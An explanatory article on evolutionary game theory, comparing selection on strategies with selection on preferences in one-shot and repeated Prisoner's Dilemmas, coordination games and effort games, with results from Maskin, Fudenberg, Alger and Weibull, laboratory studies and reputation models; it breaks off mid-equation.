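# How selection on preferences can favour cooperation, compared with selection on strategies

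## Two things selection can act on: strategies and preferences

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of behaviour spread or die out when the success of each type depends on what everybody else is doing. Biologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, partly to explain how animals fight, and economists, anthropologists and philosophers have since used it to study human behaviour. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that evolution can be cultural as well as genetic, with people adopting and dropping beliefs and norms over time. Cooperation has long been a puzzle for the theory. Someone who gives something up to help others should do worse than someone who accepts help and gives none, yet people do help, sometimes even strangers they will never meet again.

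Most work on this puzzle lets selection act on strategies, meaning rules for what to do in a game. An individual inherits a strategy and plays it. A smaller literature, mostly by economists, lets selection act on preferences. An individual then inherits a set of wants and works out what to do from them. Under some conditions, this changes the predicted outcome of a game played once from mutual defection to cooperation.

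### Paying 1 to give 3

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games* (Maskin, 2009). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one player's payoffs. The game is symmetric, so swapping the roles gives the other's.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
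| Defect | 3 | 0 |

The payoffs are easier to remember as a gift. A cooperator gives up 1 so that the other player receives 3, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators therefore gain 2 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3.

These payoffs, also called material payoffs, stand for fitness, which determines how fast a type multiplies, regardless of what the player wants. In biology, fitness is roughly the ability to survive and leave offspring, and in cultural evolution it is the ability to win imitators. Economists seldom model fitness itself. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) notes that the literature takes the material payoff to represent it. The −1 causes no problem, because adding the same baseline fitness to every payoff doesn't change which type is ahead.

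Suppose first that both players care only about their own fitness. Defecting earns 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects, so it is the better choice either way. Mutual defection is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player gains by changing alone. It is also strict, because a player who changes alone does worse, dropping from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 2 to 3. Randomising does not produce another equilibrium, because giving lowers the giver's fitness by 1 whatever the other player does.

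Two defectors get 0 each, though they would each get 2 if both cooperated. In most work on the evolution of preferences, an outcome is efficient if it gives two players the highest fitness they can get when both use the same strategy. If both cooperate with probability q, each gains 3q on average from the other's cooperation and loses q from their own. The net gain of 2q is largest when they always cooperate, so mutual cooperation is the efficient outcome of this game.

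Some authors instead maximise the sum of the two payoffs, as Maskin does and as Wang and Wu (2023) do in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*. The two definitions agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where the total is 4 when both cooperate, 2 when one does and 0 when neither does. They differ in games where the best total requires the players to do different things. In Maskin's Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers ballet and the other boxing. Meeting at either place gives one of them 2 and the other 1, a total of 3. If they get nothing when they miss each other, two players who independently follow the same rule ("go to my own favourite with probability x") can average at most 3/4 each, while a couple who toss a coin and go together average 1½ each.

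### Why defection takes over

Now suppose each individual inherits a fixed strategy, either "cooperate" or "defect". The population is very large, pairs form at random, and each pair plays once. Nearly everybody cooperates, but a small share ε are mutants who defect. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 1 − ε and a defector with probability ε, so its average fitness is 2(1 − ε) − ε, or 2 − 3ε. A defector's average fitness is 3(1 − ε), or 3 − 3ε. Defectors are exactly 1 ahead, however common they become, because both types receive gifts equally often but only cooperators lose fitness by giving them.

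To forecast what this lead does over time, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses a standard rule for reproduction, in which a type's share in the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness relative to the population average. If everybody has a baseline fitness of 5 on top of the game and 1% of the population are defectors at the start, defectors make up 1.14% after one generation. A little over thirty generations later they are the majority, and the cooperators then dwindle towards nothing. Although the fitter type gains share in every generation, the average fitness that people draw from the game, which equals twice the share of cooperators, falls from nearly 2 towards 0.

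Cooperators cannot invade a population of defectors either. If a share ε of the population cooperates, cooperators average a payoff of 3ε − 1, while defectors average 3ε.

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price gave a general test for this kind of resistance in 1973. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. Write w(x, y) for the fitness of someone who plays x against y. Then x is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy y, one of two conditions holds:

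- w(x, x) > w(y, x), so that residents do better against residents than mutants do; or
- w(x, x) = w(y, x) and w(x, y) > w(y, y), so that the two tie against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

The conditions come in this order because mutants are rare. Nearly everyone's partner is a resident, so payoffs against residents determine whether a mutant can spread, and payoffs against mutants matter only if there is a tie. Defection meets the first condition because a defector earns 0 against another defector, while a mutant who cooperates with probability q earns −q. Cooperation fails because a cooperator earns 2 against another cooperator, while a defector earns 3.

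The tie-breaking condition makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does in some other games. For example, in a game that pays each player 2 if both choose A and 1 otherwise, everyone choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 1. But mutants who choose A spread, because they earn 1 against residents, just as residents do, and 2 against each other.

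Residents can also resist mutants that do equally well against the population. In Alger and Weibull's Hawk-Dove example, two Hawks get −1 each, two Doves get 2 each, and a Hawk who meets a Dove gets 4 while the Dove gets nothing. If everyone plays Hawk with probability 2/3, Hawks and Doves both average 2/3 against the population, so nobody gains or loses by deviating. The mixture is stable because it does better against pure Hawks and pure Doves than they do against their own kind: it earns −2/3 against a Hawk, compared with −1 for another Hawk, and 10/3 against a Dove, compared with 2 for another Dove. However, a population of Doves would average 2, which is higher than the mixture's 2/3.

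By definition, an evolutionarily stable strategy is a best reply to itself in terms of fitness. Alger and Weibull conclude that a population playing such a strategy behaves as if its members were rational and each maximised their own material payoff. In a one-shot game with random pairing, selection on fixed strategies therefore leads to the same behaviour as that of the selfish player in economics textbooks.

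### Stuck at the worse of two conventions

Defection wins in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defectors can invade a population of cooperators. Outcomes can be inefficient for a different reason, as a coordination game in Alger and Weibull's survey shows. Two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, they get 2 each, if both choose b, they get 1 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. For example, a and b could be two standards for doing a job together, with a the better one.

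Both conventions are strict Nash equilibria, so both are evolutionarily stable. If a small share ε of mutants playing a enters a population where everyone plays b, the mutants average 2ε, because they score only when they meet each other, while the residents average 1 − ε. With 1% mutants, the mutants average 0.02 and the residents 0.99, so the mutants disappear. Mutants would do better than residents only if 2ε exceeded 1 − ε, which requires them to make up more than a third of the population.

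A larger reward for hunting stag lowers the share of stag hunters needed for selection to favour them, but never to zero. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) describes the Stag Hunt, in which hunting hare always gives a payoff of 1, while hunting stag gives R, which is more than 1, if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Stag hunters then do better once their share of the population exceeds 1/R, which is a half when R is 2 and a tenth when R is 10. Selection alone cannot raise a rare stag-hunting mutant to that share.

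In a coordination game, a population that has reached the efficient convention will keep it, but getting there is difficult. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperators would not stay cooperative even if it started that way. A theory that predicts efficient outcomes therefore has to explain both how a population reaches them and why it stays there.

### Inheriting wants instead of moves

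Alger points out that if strategies were inherited, people would have had to inherit a separate automatic response for each of the many kinds of interaction they face. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people understand the situations they are in and choose how to act. Economists start from choice and describe a player by a utility function, which assigns a number to every combination of the player's own strategy and the other's, with higher numbers for combinations the player likes better. They use the function as a compact way to write down this ranking and don't suppose that people carry the numbers in their heads.

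Combining the two ideas gives what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. In these models, each individual inherits a utility function. When two individuals meet, each chooses the strategy that maximises his or her own utility given what the other does, so they play a Nash equilibrium of the game with utilities, rather than fitness, as payoffs. Their actions then yield fitness according to the original table, and fitness determines how many individuals in the next generation inherit each utility function. Modellers usually assume that behaviour adjusts much faster than preferences do, so they can work out the equilibrium first and then apply selection.

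Utility has no direct effect on reproduction. Someone who gives up 1 unit of payoff so that a stranger gains 3 is still 1 unit worse off, however good giving feels. Preferences affect reproduction only through the player's own behaviour and, if the other player can tell what those preferences are, through the other player's behaviour.

In the simplest departure from self-interest, a player's utility equals their own fitness plus α times the other player's. Alger calls such preferences altruistic when α is positive and spiteful when it is negative. In the running example, cooperating changes utility by −1 + 3α whatever the other player does, so a player always cooperates if α is above 1/3 and always defects if it is below.

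Selection on preferences does not by itself favour cooperation. If a few people with α = 1/2 enter a population of purely self-interested people, they cooperate with everybody, collect −1 in nearly every meeting, and die out just as people who inherit the strategy "cooperate" do. Alger and Weibull note that selection on strategies is a special case of selection on preferences, provided that the allowed utility functions include ones that make a single strategy best against everything.

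The interesting preferences are those that make a player's best choice depend on what the partner does. Suppose someone prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperator, so that mutual cooperation gives them a utility of 4 but a fitness of 2, while utility equals fitness for the other three outcomes. This person's best reply to cooperation is to cooperate (4 beats 3), and their best reply to defection is to defect (0 beats −1), which makes them a conditional cooperator. When two conditional cooperators meet, their fitness payoffs are still those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their utilities are those of a coordination game in which mutual cooperation is one of two strict equilibria. How much this helps them depends mainly on whether players can tell what preferences their partners have.

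The game itself determines which strategies are possible, but, as Alger stresses, the set of possible preference types is undetermined at the outset and the modeller has to choose it. Some models admit only different values of α. Others admit every continuous utility function, or let a player's utility depend on the partner's type. A result that some preference is stable therefore means that it is stable against the rivals the modeller included.

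### Efficient outcomes, a taste for efficiency, and altruism

Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that evolution leads to efficient outcomes, that it makes people care about efficiency, and that it makes people altruistic.

Whether an outcome is efficient depends only on the fitness table, so players can reach one without aiming for efficiency. In the coordination game, two selfish players who both play a are at the efficient outcome, and neither has a reason to switch. The conditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma also reach the efficient outcome, though they are not trying to maximise total fitness.

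An efficiency preference is a player's wish to make the sum of both payoffs as large as possible. Wang and Wu include it among their basic types. In the running example, it leads to cooperation every time, since the gift always adds 2 to the total. In the coordination game, it doesn't guarantee the better convention. Two players who care only about the sum can stay at the inferior one, because if either switched alone, the total would fall from 2 to 0.

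The preference also has a weakness, which Wang and Wu call excessive benevolence. A player who cares only about the total payoff does not mind who gets it, and so cooperates even with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a total of 2 is better than 0. The cooperator then gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

Altruism is a matter of degree. At α = 1, the altruist's utility is the sum of the two payoffs, so equal concern for the other player is equivalent to a preference for efficiency. Wang and Wu remark that the preference can be read either as a disinterested, utilitarian concern for the total or as caring about the other person as much as oneself. Both readings imply the same choices in these games. At other weights, altruism and efficiency can favour different choices. Someone with α = 1/2 would not pay 1 to give another person 1.5 (−1 + 0.75 is negative), although the gift would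 raise the total. Someone with α = 2 would pay 1 to give another person 0.6, although this would lower the total.

A proof that only efficient outcomes survive selection therefore does not show which preferences the survivors have. Similarly, someone who cooperates with a stranger in a one-shot game may be an altruist, may care about the total payoff, or may be a conditional cooperator who expects the stranger to cooperate too.

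### Four cases

Selection can act on strategies or on preferences, and the game can be one-shot or repeated between the same two players, which gives four cases. So far, the running example has shown the outcome of only one, a one-shot game with fixed strategies, which ends in defection.

When a game is repeated, a player's move can depend on earlier moves, so strategies can reward cooperation with further cooperation. Maskin notes that repetition alone tells us very little about how much players will cooperate, because any level from none to full can occur in equilibrium. Adding evolution narrows this range. In the simulations in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), large populations under moderately strong selection reach the highest payoff available, even when cooperation is very costly.

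The boldest claims for the indirect evolutionary approach concern preferences in one-shot games. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports robust cooperation across all classes of two-strategy games. Alger and Weibull's survey is more guarded. The literature they review finds that selection favours self-interest when people cannot see each other's preferences, the population is large and pairs form at random.

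Preferences can also evolve in repeated games, where the two sources of cooperation mix. Wang and Wu cite a 2026 study by Avataneo in which universalism does better when partners are unlikely to meet again, while particularism, which treats people differently according to their type, does better when they are likely to.

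## What selection on strategies achieves when the game is repeated

Selfish players can reach the efficient outcome if they are likely enough to meet again. Suppose the same two people play the running example repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each cares only about their own total fitness across all rounds. Since the partner can now respond, a defector has to weigh a gain of 1 in the current round against any later loss from that response.

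### How likely another round has to be

The bluntest response to defection is permanent retaliation, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. If both players follow this rule, each earns 2 in every round. The second round takes place with probability δ and the third with probability δ², so the expected total is 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects in the first round gets 3 and then nothing, because the partner stops giving. Cooperation is therefore a best reply if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3, that is, if δ is at least 1/3. At that value the game lasts only one and a half rounds on average. No punishment can be harsher, because a player can always get at least 0 by defecting, so no strategy makes constant cooperation an equilibrium when δ is below 1/3.

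A milder rule, which Maskin also discusses, is to cooperate in the first round, and afterwards to cooperate if both players did the same thing in the previous round and defect otherwise. After a single defection, both players defect for one round and then, having acted alike, cooperate again. The defector gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2. Cooperating is at least as good if 2 + 2δ ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/2. Someone who defects in every round gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which leads to the same threshold.

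This rule needs a higher δ, but it copes well with slips. If one player defects by mistake, two permanent retaliators never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players, who each copy their partner's last move, take turns defecting and average 1 each until there is another slip. Two players who cooperate if they acted alike in the previous round both defect in the next round and then return to cooperating.

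All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know, both defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The folk theorem

Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with almost every other outcome, a result that game theorists call the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from a player's reservation value, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold them. In the running example it is 0, the most that a player can get against a constant defector. For any pair of average payoffs that the players can reach by some mixture of outcomes, and that gives both of them more than their reservation values, some Nash equilibrium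 of the repeated game produces that pair if δ is close enough to 1.

The proof uses permanent retaliation again. The players follow a pattern of moves that yields the chosen payoffs, and if one departs from it, the other holds that player to the reservation value forever. A patient player won't give up a long stream of positive payoffs for a single gain. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the threat is also credible, since mutual defection is an equilibrium of each round on its own.

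Some equilibria are very lopsided. For example, one player might cooperate in every round while the other cooperates in only two out of five, so the first averages 0.2 and the second 2.6. The exploited player accepts this because the alternative is 0. Since such equilibria exist alongside others at every level of mutual cooperation, Maskin calls the theory "practically unfalsifiable".

### Which strategies can mutants displace?

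Selection might narrow the range of equilibria by removing the inefficient ones. Maskin's account of his work with Drew Fudenberg begins with a population that always defects, in a game that never ends, where success is the average payoff per round. A few permanent retaliators enter. Against a resident they lose 1 in the first round and get 0 from then on, so they average 0, the same as residents get from each other. Because retaliators average 2 against one another, they spread under the tie-breaking condition for evolutionary stability.

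The tie exists only because a single loss doesn't affect an average over infinitely many rounds. If the game instead continues after each round with probability δ < 1, the first-round loss counts. With a share ε of permanent retaliators in the population, a retaliator earns 2ε/(1 − δ) − (1 − ε) and an always-defector earns 3ε. Retaliators earn more when ε exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 5.6% when δ is 0.9 and about 0.5% when δ is 0.99. Stag hunters in the one-shot Stag Hunt also need a minimum share to do better, but in the repeated game this minimum approaches zero as δ approaches 1.

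Always-defect is unusually easy to displace. Maskin's next population consists of alternators, who all cooperate in one round and defect in the next, and who defect forever once anybody breaks the pattern. They average 1, half of what they could get. A mutant who breaks the pattern averages 0 against them, and one who keeps to it does no better than they do, so no mutant can gain and the alternators stay. For the same reason, a population that cooperates in one round out of three and averages 2/3 is also safe from mutants, and so are populations that defect more often, with averages as close to 0 as one likes.

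The result changes if every player occasionally makes the wrong move, which sometimes breaks the pattern. Consider a mutant who behaves exactly like an alternator until the pattern breaks, then cooperates once as a signal. If the partner cooperates in the same round, the mutant cooperates from then on, and otherwise the mutant defects for ever. Against alternators the mutant loses out in one round, which again disappears in the long-run average. But when two mutants meet, they average almost 2 after the break, while an alternator who meets a mutant averages 0. The signal is a secret handshake that lets mutants recognise each other and play efficiently together. In Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, players misperceive each other's moves instead of making wrong ones, and the same argument holds. He also speculates, without testing the idea, that immigration might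 help a society to become cooperative by supplying both mutants and misunderstandings.

### Fudenberg and Maskin's two theorems

The general results apply to symmetric two-player games. Here an outcome is efficient if it maximises the sum of the two payoffs, and the floor is the smallest payoff that either player receives in any efficient outcome. In the running example the only efficient outcome gives each player 2, so the floor is 2. In the Battle of the Sexes, an efficient outcome gives one partner 2 and the other 1, so the floor is 1.

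By Theorem 1, if players make mistakes with a small enough positive probability and discount the future at a small enough positive rate, two players who use the same evolutionarily stable strategy cannot earn appreciably less than the floor. By Theorem 2, such strategies exist. For any payoff at or above the floor that both players can receive at once, there are mistake and discount rates at which some evolutionarily stable strategy gives both players a payoff arbitrarily close to it.

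"Evolutionarily stable" is weaker here than in Maynard Smith and Price's test, since it requires only that no mutant does better than the residents. Bernergård (2010), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, sets out the other conditions of the original 1990 version. Players don't discount future payoffs, and their strategies must be simple enough for a machine with finitely many states to carry out. Mistakes are so rare that they only break ties, so players compare two strategies first by what happens without mistakes, then by what happens after one mistake, and so on.

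The proof considers the lowest payoff a player can get under a stable strategy. Since the strategy has finitely many states, there is some history of moves after which its payoff is lowest. Mistakes ensure that play sometimes reaches this history. If the payoff there did not belong to any efficient outcome, mutants could copy the residents everywhere else, signal at that point, and then play efficiently with each other. They would spread, so the strategy would not be stable. The lowest payoff must therefore belong to an efficient outcome. This puts it at or above the floor, so the payoff from the start of the game is too.

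In the running example, this means that players must return to an average payoff of 2 after any mistake. Permanent retaliation fails this test because the average falls to 0 after one mistake, and tit-for-tat fails because it falls to 1. The rule of cooperating if both players acted alike in the previous round passes. It also resists invasion by constant defectors, who average only 1.5 against it, and Maskin reports that it is evolutionarily stable for exactly these payoffs.

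The theorems guarantee less when efficiency requires the two players to receive different amounts. In the Battle of the Sexes, full cooperation gives an average of 1½ each, but evolutionary stability guarantees only about 1. Maskin also constructs a game in which the efficient outcomes pay one player 4 and the other 1, while a third action, d, pays 2 each if both play it. Everybody plays d, and if one player deviates, the two switch for ever to the efficient outcome that pays the deviator 1 and the other player 4. The total payoff under d is 4 when it could be 5, yet no mutant can exploit this inefficiency, because the signalling trick works only when the punishment is inefficient.

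Repetition can also move a population out of the worse of two conventions, where one-shot selection leaves it stuck. Demichelis (2012), in *Evolution towards efficient coordination in repeated games*, studies games in which the best outcome is the same for both players and is already an equilibrium. He finds that as the number of rounds grows, average payoffs in any evolutionarily stable set of strategies approach the efficient level. The opening moves serve as messages. Mutants who would not punish a deviation earn the same as residents as long as nobody deviates, so they can become more common by drift. A later mutant who suggests the better convention can then coordinate on it with them. If the two players always get equal payoffs, as in the coordination game with conventions worth 2 and 1, one round is enough to convey the suggestion. Otherwise the number of signalling rounds grows only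 with the square root of the game's length.

### Drift, and the return of defection

Drift can also undermine cooperation. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum argued in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one without randomisation, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) explains that their result depends on allowing different mutants into the population at the same time. Suppose everyone plays tit-for-tat, except for a few mutants who defect in the first round and copy their partner afterwards. When a tit-for-tat player meets one of these mutants, the two take turns defecting, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose there are also mutants of a second kind, who retaliate only after two defections in a row. They ignore the opening defection, so they average almost 2 against the first kind, and they do as well as tit-for-tat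 against everyone else. Tit-for-tat resists each kind of mutant separately, but the second kind can spread while the first is present.

Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable because it behaves exactly like unconditional cooperation while everyone cooperates. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how unconditional cooperators can become common by chance, which lets defectors exploit them. When δ is 0.9, a cooperative pair earns 20 in total. A constant defector earns 3 from each tit-for-tat player and 30 from each unconditional cooperator, so defectors earn more than cooperators once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population.

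García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, generalise the point. If another round is likely enough, then for every equilibrium of such a game there is a mutant that does equally well, can drift into the population, and gives a second mutant an advantage. These changes can make a population more cooperative or less. For example, in a population of constant defectors, people who defect first and then copy their partner behave like everyone else. Once they make up about 10% (again with δ at 0.9), a newcomer does better by cooperating in the first two rounds and copying thereafter. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* predicts cycles of more and less cooperation. In an earlier version of the argument, van Veelen and Garcia (2010) conclude that populations will on average be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative.

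These results do not contradict Fudenberg and Maskin's, because the definitions of stability differ. Fudenberg and Maskin require only that a single type of mutant cannot do better, and the mistakes in their model also remove some of the ties that drift relies on. Take a population whose members cooperate if both players acted alike, and add an unconditional cooperator. After one slip by either player, the two moves differ, so the resident defects. The other cooperates, so the moves differ again, and the resident goes on collecting 3 a round while the unconditional cooperator loses 1. Unconditional cooperators therefore shrink in number. In a tit-for-tat population, mistakes instead favour unconditional cooperators, because they forgive quickly and so avoid an exchange of retaliation that would lower their payoffs.

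Complexity matters for similar reasons. If watching and remembering what a partner does takes effort, an unconditional cooperator saves that effort and has an advantage over tit-for-tat. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson modelled this in 1992 by favouring the simpler of two strategies with equal payoffs, and they still found that stability requires efficient play. A strategy can survive the pressure towards simplicity if it actually uses its threat to defect. For example, players might defect in the first round and then cooperate whenever both made the same move in the previous round. Two such players forgo the gains from cooperation in the first round and cooperate from the second, but an unconditional cooperator who meets one is exploited in every round.

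The conclusion changes when costs do more than break ties. Van Veelen and García, in *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), assume small but positive costs and a game that may end. Always-defect is then the only evolutionarily stable strategy, and mutants of any kind die out if their share of the population is below a fixed threshold. But if the costs are small enough, nearly neutral mutants still open paths out of full defection.

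Whether populations mostly cooperate depends partly on their size, the mutation rate and the strength of selection. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* simulates strategies that are lists of probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round or two. Individuals tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally switch to a random strategy. In populations of 100 with few mutations, payoffs remain low in many gift games. With 1,000 individuals, a mutation rate of 1% and strong enough selection, the population spends nearly all its time cooperating. Cooperative phases usually end when strategies drift towards excessive leniency, and the varied mix of strategies in a large population slows this drift. Cooperation remains high even when giving costs 99.7% of what the gift is worth, compared with 33% in the running example.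 However, most of these games are infinitely long, and mutation favours strategies whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1. When mutations are spread evenly instead, the process is much less efficient.

In *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem*, André (2023) objects to both sides of this debate. The signalling mutant and the drifting mutant both generate selection only when mutants meet each other. Such meetings are rare, so this selection is weak and any stronger force will outweigh it. He proposes instead that a complex strategy can evolve only if its complexity is useful against the existing population. This condition removes most equilibria of repeated games and leaves reciprocal cooperation only where individuals already have some immediate interest in cooperating, which would exclude the Prisoner's Dilemma.

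### Repeated games in the laboratory

Experiments show which equilibria people reach when they play for money. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette published the best-known study in 2011 and describe its design in their 2016 survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The study divided 266 participants among six treatments, which combined three payoff tables with a 50% or 75% chance of another round. Participants played an average of 33 to 77 repeated games, depending on the treatment, so they could learn. Permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 72% in the first table, 40% in the second and 8% in the third. Cooperation was thus an equilibrium in five of the six treatments.

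The paper concludes that cooperation can prevail among experienced players, but only under stricter conditions than cooperation being an equilibrium. One such condition is that cooperating is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to be a constant defector or someone who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Only three of the six treatments meet this condition, and the paper found that meeting it does not guarantee high cooperation.

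The 2016 survey pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. It includes a prediction for a game that, after rescaling, has the same payoffs as the running example. The table gives the predicted percentage of people who cooperate in the first round. It also gives the share of permanent retaliators above which cooperating has a higher payoff than defecting, calculated from (1 − δ)/2δ.

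| Chance of another round | Retaliators needed | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | impossible | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate at similar rates whatever the chance of another round. As players gain experience, cooperation falls where no equilibrium supports it and rises where even a few retaliators make it worthwhile, as theory predicts. This explains why early experiments, in which people played one repeated game per treatment, found only small effects of repetition. These rates are estimates from a statistical model, and fewer than half of the participants played a fifteenth game. People in a laboratory change their strategies by learning, which resembles selection but is not reproduction, and selection could also act on the learning rules themselves.

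### Strangers with a record

Two people who meet only once cannot retaliate against each other, but their later partners can retaliate for them if they learn what happened. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) studies a very large population in which patient, selfish players meet at random for a single round. Before playing, each sees a few of the partner's past moves against others. The model also includes a small fraction of people who follow fixed habits regardless of their interests. This rules out some earlier explanations of cooperation among strangers, such as the threat that one defection will set off a chain of defections through the whole community. With even one habitual defector, everyone would expect the chain to have started already.

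Whether cooperation survives depends on whether a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator or against a defector. If the gain is larger against a defector, and players see at least two of a partner's past moves, cooperation is an equilibrium. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more, and some defect after seeing exactly one. If the gain is larger against a cooperator, people do best by defecting against partners with good records, so a good record brings no reward and universal defection is essentially the only equilibrium.

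The running example lies exactly on the boundary, because giving costs 1 whatever the partner does. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, but Heller and Mohlin note that defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome. A partner's record doesn't affect the cost of giving, so nobody has a strict reason to treat good and bad records differently.

More information about context changes this. Suppose that people see only whether each of their partner's past meetings ended in mutual cooperation or in conflict. Defecting against someone who was going to defect anyway adds no conflict to one's record, but defecting against a cooperator does, so people have a reason to defect only against partners with bad records. Cooperation is stable in this sense if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is less than half of what the cooperator loses. The running example meets this condition, with a gain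 of 1 and a loss of 3.

The factor of one half arises because a conflict marks two people. To deter a defection that gains 1, later partners must withhold gifts worth 3 with a total probability of at least 1/3. Each conflict leads future partners of both players, including the innocent one, to withhold gifts. At the minimum probability of 1/3, it therefore causes 2/3 of a new defection on average, and defection dies out. If the cost of giving were more than half of the benefit, each defection would cause more than one further defection, and distrust would spread until nearly everyone defected. The same condition applies if people see both players' moves in each past meeting.

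Heller and Mohlin also find a form of record that supports cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma. It includes how someone treated cooperators but not how they treated defectors, so refusing to help a defector never damages their own reputation. However, universal defection is also an equilibrium under all of these forms of record.

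## How preferences that differ from fitness can spread

In repeated games, and among strangers whose past behaviour is known, people cooperate because others will respond later to what they do. No one can respond later in a one-shot game, but a player's preferences can still affect how the other player acts if the other player knows them beforehand. For example, people treat a partner they know to be vengeful differently from one they know to be meek. The early models of preference evolution relied on this effect and assumed that both players see each other's preferences perfectly.

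### Play first, then preferences

Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, gave the method its name, and Güth and Peleg break it into two steps. The modeller first works out how each possible pair of preference types would play against each other, then replaces their utilities with the fitness that this play produces. The result is a table whose rows and columns are preference types instead of actions. Maynard Smith and Price's test for evolutionary stability applies to it as to any other game.

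In the model, play adjusts faster than preferences, so residents play an equilibrium against a rare mutant before selection acts. Few residents will have met such a mutant before, so they must work out their reply from what they can see of its preferences.

The table is well defined only if each pair of types has a single equilibrium. When a pair has several, Alger and Weibull call a preference stable if residents earn more than rare mutants in every equilibrium, and unstable if some mutant, however rare, earns more in at least one. Some preferences are then neither stable nor unstable.

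### What a visible preference does to the other player

The running example shows the effect most clearly if one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A self-interested second mover defects whatever the first mover does. A first mover who knows this defects too, and both get 0. Now suppose that the second mover values mutual cooperation at 4, as the conditional cooperator described earlier does, and that the first mover knows it. The first mover then gets 2 by giving and 0 by not giving, so the first mover gives, the second returns the gift, and both get 2. Returning the gift lowers the second mover's fitness by 1, but without the preference the first mover would not have given.

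Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, trace this idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 about the advantage of committing oneself to a way of deciding, and to Robert Frank, who argued that emotions can create such a commitment. A self-interested second mover's promise to return a gift would not be credible, because the second mover would do better by breaking it once the gift had arrived. A second mover who prefers to return gifts would want to keep the promise.

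A preference for revenge can spread in the same way. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, studies people who retaliate against those who have harmed them, even though it is too late to prevent the damage. Mutants with this inclination do better than those without it. Retaliating lowers their own payoff, but others are less likely to harm someone who is known to retaliate.

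### Altruism when efforts reinforce each other

Commitment also matters when players move at the same time, because each chooses based on what the other is likely to do. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compare how well people with different degrees of altruism do when they interact rationally. In their game, two players choose how much effort to put in. If one chooses a and the other b, the first gets a(kb + m − a) and the second gets b(ka + m − b). Here m is the basic return on a unit of effort, and k measures how much each player's effort adds to the return on the other's. Each player's payoff is also reduced by the square of their own effort, so each extra unit of effort reduces it by more than the last.

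When m = 1 and k = 0.5, a self-interested player's best effort, (m + kb)/2, rises with the partner's effort b. Economists call such efforts strategic complements. Two self-interested players both choose 2/3 and get 0.444 each. They would get 0.5 each if both chose 1, but neither takes into account how their own effort helps the other.

If players add α times their partner's payoff to their own when they decide, the best effort becomes (m + k(1 + α)b)/2, which is larger for an altruist. Suppose a few people with α = 1/3 enter a self-interested population. When an altruist meets a resident, the altruist chooses 0.727. If the resident stayed at 2/3, the altruist would get only 0.441. But the resident recognises the altruist and raises their own effort to 0.682, which lifts the altruist's fitness to 0.446. Residents get 0.444 from each other, so altruists spread. The resident who meets an altruist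 gets even more, 0.465, but this hardly affects the residents' average while altruists are rare.

Selection favours more altruism only up to a point. Suppose that all residents have weight α. A mutant's weight matters only through the effort it leads to, and some weight leads to any given effort. The most successful mutant is therefore the one who chooses the best effort given that the resident will respond. For each extra unit of the mutant's effort, the resident adds k(1 + α)/2 units, and each of those is worth ka to the mutant. The best effort for the mutant satisfies

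m + kb − 2a + ka · k(1 + α)/2 = 0,

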